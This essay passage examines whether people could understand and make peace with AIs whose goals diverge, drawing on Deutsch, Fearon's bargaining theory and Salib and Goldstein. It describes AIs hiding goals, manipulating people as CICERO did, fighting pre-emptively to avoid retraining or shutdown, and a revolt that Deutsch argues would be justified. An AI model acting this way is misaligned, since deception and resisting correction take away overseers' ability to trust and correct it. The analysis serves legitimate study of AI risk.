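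People might not have to follow all of an AI's reasoning. A proof that takes years to find may take only an afternoon to check. But if people read a summary instead, and an AI decides what goes into it, they are relying on that AI's honesty. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack already had to rely on an AI to read most of the agents' records.

Deutsch answered that the teenagers wouldn't get 20,000 years ahead all at once. They would first have done 10,000 years of thinking, before that 5,000, and at some point only one, when "they would like to take us along with them". If they were five years ahead, we could adopt their better ideas and argue them out of their worse ones. Harris objected that this might happen within minutes or hours. Deutsch replied that people would first have the technology to make it happen over years, in the form of brain add-ons that would let us use the same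 hardware as the AIs.

At a million times human speed, a year of thinking takes about 32 seconds and five years takes less than three minutes. At ten times human speed, five years of thinking takes six months, which leaves time for a good many arguments. So Deutsch's answer depends on how fast AIs are when their goals start to diverge from ours. The universality thesis implies that a brain with good enough implants could keep up, but he also needs several empirical claims:

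1. AIs will speed up gradually, so their goals will differ from ours only slightly for a long time.
2. People will notice the differences during that time.
3. Brain implants will be ready before AIs become very fast.
4. AIs will want to take people along with them.

Harris doubted the claim about implants because building a superhuman AI might be easier than learning how to connect one to a brain, and we might even need the AI to tell us how. Deutsch thought this was "a bit implausible" but gave no evidence about which would come first. Implants can now help some paralysed people move a cursor, but they don't come close to making anyone think a million times faster.

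The claim that AIs will want to take us along is about their goals, so Deutsch can't infer it from what humans can understand. An AI that was a year ahead of us and had started to want something else might prefer that we not find out until it was two years ahead.

Deutsch also told Naval that AGIs wouldn't suddenly multiply. If an AGI copies itself onto the same computer, each copy gets half the memory and processing power. Otherwise somebody has to buy another computer, and he expects AGIs to earn the money for it. Law-abiding AGIs may spread that way, but a company can also pay for the hardware, as OpenAI did for its hacking test.

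### Arguing with a machine that understands you

People can argue with the AI if there is enough time. In a discussion about children, Deutsch told Naval that if you can't persuade somebody of something, "there's a reason for that". With a paperclip maximiser, the reason might be that nothing in the argument matters to it.

Deutsch's plan also requires people to recognise which of an AI's ideas are better than their own. An AI that understood people well could work out which bad arguments they would believe. It could use their hopes and fears without sharing them.

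*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, cites research from 2024 in which GPT-4, now an old model, did about as well as humans or better on most tests of understanding what others think. In one standard test of this kind, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a green cabinet, and somebody moves it to a blue one while he is out. To predict where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, you have to keep track of his false belief.

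Meta's researchers built CICERO to play Diplomacy, a strategy game in which players negotiate alliances. CICERO played better than the average human, partly by persuading people to form alliances with it and then breaking those alliances. It had to predict what its allies would agree to, but it was trying to beat them.

If the universality thesis is true, people could eventually understand any trick an AI played on them, just as victims of con men often understand the trick after losing their money. But understanding protects people only if they have it before they act and know which conversations to be suspicious of.

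### Why parties who understand each other still fight

People and an AI with different goals could still make a deal. Deutsch thinks a superintelligence would hardly need to fight us for resources, because there are enough atoms in the universe. But a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible can always use more atoms, and ours are nearby. Even so, if both sides would lose a lot by fighting, they have a reason to divide the resources peacefully.

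In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks why rational states sometimes fight instead of reaching a deal that both prefer. In his example, two sides must divide $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each side, so any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both.

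Suppose the stake is worth 1, side A wins a war with probability *p*, and war costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. If neither side minds risk, both prefer a deal to war when it gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Because war always has some cost, such deals always exist if the sides can divide the stake finely enough. Fearon finds two main reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach one.

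One obstacle to a deal is that each side has private information and a reason to lie about it. If both sides in the $100 example were sure they would win, each would value war at $80 and no split could satisfy them both. They could correct this mistake by comparing what they knew, but each would get a better deal by seeming stronger than it was. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan knew much more than Russia did about how well the Japanese army could fight. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its army, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

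The universality thesis is little help when information is hidden. Russia's generals could have understood Japan's plan, but they hadn't seen it. Similarly, people might be able to understand everything an AI knows about its own abilities but have no way to make the AI reveal it.

Fearon's other reason is that the sides may be unable to bind themselves to keep a promise, which can cause a war even when nobody has any secrets. Suppose people and an AI will divide a stake tomorrow, and the AI is quickly becoming stronger. People have a 0.5 chance of winning everything if they fight today, but only a 0.1 chance if they fight tomorrow. On either day, each side loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the stake by fighting.

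| | Today | Tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Value of fighting to people | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 |
| Value of fighting to the AI | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Most the AI would concede to avoid a fight | 0.6 | 0.2 |

If the AI promised people half the stake tomorrow and kept its promise, each side would get 0.5, which is better than the 0.4 each would expect from fighting today. But tomorrow the AI will be able to get 0.8 by fighting, so it won't let people have more than 0.2. Both sides can work this out today. Even a promise of 0.4 isn't credible, so people do better by fighting now, although both sides would prefer a deal the AI could be trusted to keep.

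Fearon emphasises that in cases like this the states "understand each other's motivations perfectly". They distrust each other because of the situation they are in. He suggests such distrust may have contributed to the Soviet invasion of Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny islands that he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. People might have the same worry about an AI that asked for a little more computing power.

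An AI could also have a reason to fight early. If it knew its developers planned to retrain it next month, it would be in a weaker position if it waited. If the developers had just read its reasoning and found a goal they disliked, their understanding might even make the fight start sooner.

The stronger side can sometimes solve the problem by giving up some of its future strength. If the AI accepted limits that kept the odds even tomorrow, fighting would still be worth 0.4 to people then, so they could refuse any deal that gave them less and would have no reason to fight today. The AI would have to be unable to remove the limits later, and people would have to be able to check them.

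People might also have an advantage that Fearon's states don't. If they could read an AI's mind well enough to see that it valued keeping promises for its own sake, they could believe its promises. This would be a good use of comprehension, but it works only if the AI really has that value and won't lose it as it grows stronger. The AI would also need a reason to believe people's promises, and people have no code for it to inspect.

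Some stakes, such as control of the only off switch, are hard to divide. Powell (2006) argues that even these cases are commitment problems. For instance, both sides would do better by drawing lots for the switch than by fighting over it, if the loser could be trusted to accept the result.

### Correction, slavery and revolt

People who understood an AI's bad goal might want to correct it, but they would need control of the AI, because it would resist if it were trying to protect its final goal.

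Deutsch also thinks this kind of control can be wrong. In *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a talk to a Cambridge audience, he argued that AGIs are people and that trying to shackle an AGI's thinking is slavery. He told Naval that an AGI that doesn't own the computer it runs on is a slave, because "it doesn't even own its own body". This is why he thinks the revolt he predicted to Harris would be justified.

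He doesn't need to assume AGIs would share all our goals. Citizens disagree about a lot, and he thinks we could adapt our institutions of property and politics to include AGIs. If an AGI made a billion copies of itself, for example, we would have to decide whether each copy got a vote or all of them shared one. He thinks people could solve such problems "with a bit of goodwill".

Deutsch's warning is a serious objection to any plan that relies on permanent control. It may hold even if AGIs aren't people, because a paperclip maximiser would also want to escape from anyone who limited its output. But freeing an AI only removes its reason to fight the people confining it, not any other reasons it has to fight us. A freed maximiser would still want our steel to make paperclips.

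Controlling what someone thinks is also different from controlling what they do. We let people think about burglary but try to stop them from committing it. Deutsch could consistently want AGIs to be subject to the same laws as people, and people would then need enough power to enforce those laws.

### Making peace more valuable than war

Salib and Goldstein think the law could give humans and AIs a reason to keep the peace. They assume the AIs' goals conflict with ours to some extent, and their argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious or deserve rights.

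Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. If its goals match its owner's by 40 per cent and a replacement's would match by 80 per cent, the owner has a strong incentive to replace it. The AI has an equally good reason to prevent this. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a simple game in which "attack" means trying to disempower the other side permanently. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AIs down or retraining them.

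| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AIs do better by attacking in either case, and so do the humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both sides still have reason to attack even when they understand the payoffs.

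Threatening to punish the AIs wouldn't help, because they already expect humans to shut them down. A right not to be deleted might help a little, but Salib and Goldstein consider it unreliable. It makes AIs better off only by making humans worse off, so AIs would expect humans to take it away when it became too burdensome. It also works only for some payoffs. In their model, no right of this kind can produce a stable peace if a successful attack on a peaceful opponent is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000.

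They propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. Humans might then give an AI computing power in return for a cancer cure. Each side would get something it valued more than what it gave up. Understanding the AI would be useful because humans would need to know its goals to offer it something it valued.

A contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, because no victim would be left to sue after a breach. Salib and Goldstein rely instead on a very large number of small trades. Suppose, for illustration, that future trade is worth an extra 3,000 to each side. Peace then gives each side 6,000, while attacking a peaceful partner still gives 5,000 and ends the trade, so neither side wants to attack first. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Each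 side must therefore also expect the other to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help create that expectation.

AIs that owned property would also have something to lose, so courts could punish them for fraud or violence. Humans could then restrain AIs without trying to control their thoughts, an approach Deutsch might well accept.

This proposal is more promising than hoping that an AI will come to share our goals, but it works only as long as the AI gains from trade. Fearon describes two gunslingers who each want most to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future cooperation can't deter them, however long they expect to live side by side, because a dead man can't retaliate. Trade helps if it changes what they want most. If one of them were the only doctor in town, the other might prefer to keep him alive, but the doctor would be in danger again if the other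 later learned medicine.

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to moderately powerful AIs for a similar reason. An AI that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from us and risk nothing by attacking. If people expected an AI to reach that point soon, they would again be the side that is stronger now than it will be later.

Salib and Goldstein think that day could be further off than it seems, because people might remain useful even if AIs became better at every job. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because an hour of surgery is worth more than an hour of typing. An AI might hire people for the same reason. But people need food and somewhere to live, and an AI might decide that their work was worth less to it than the land and energy that kept them alive.
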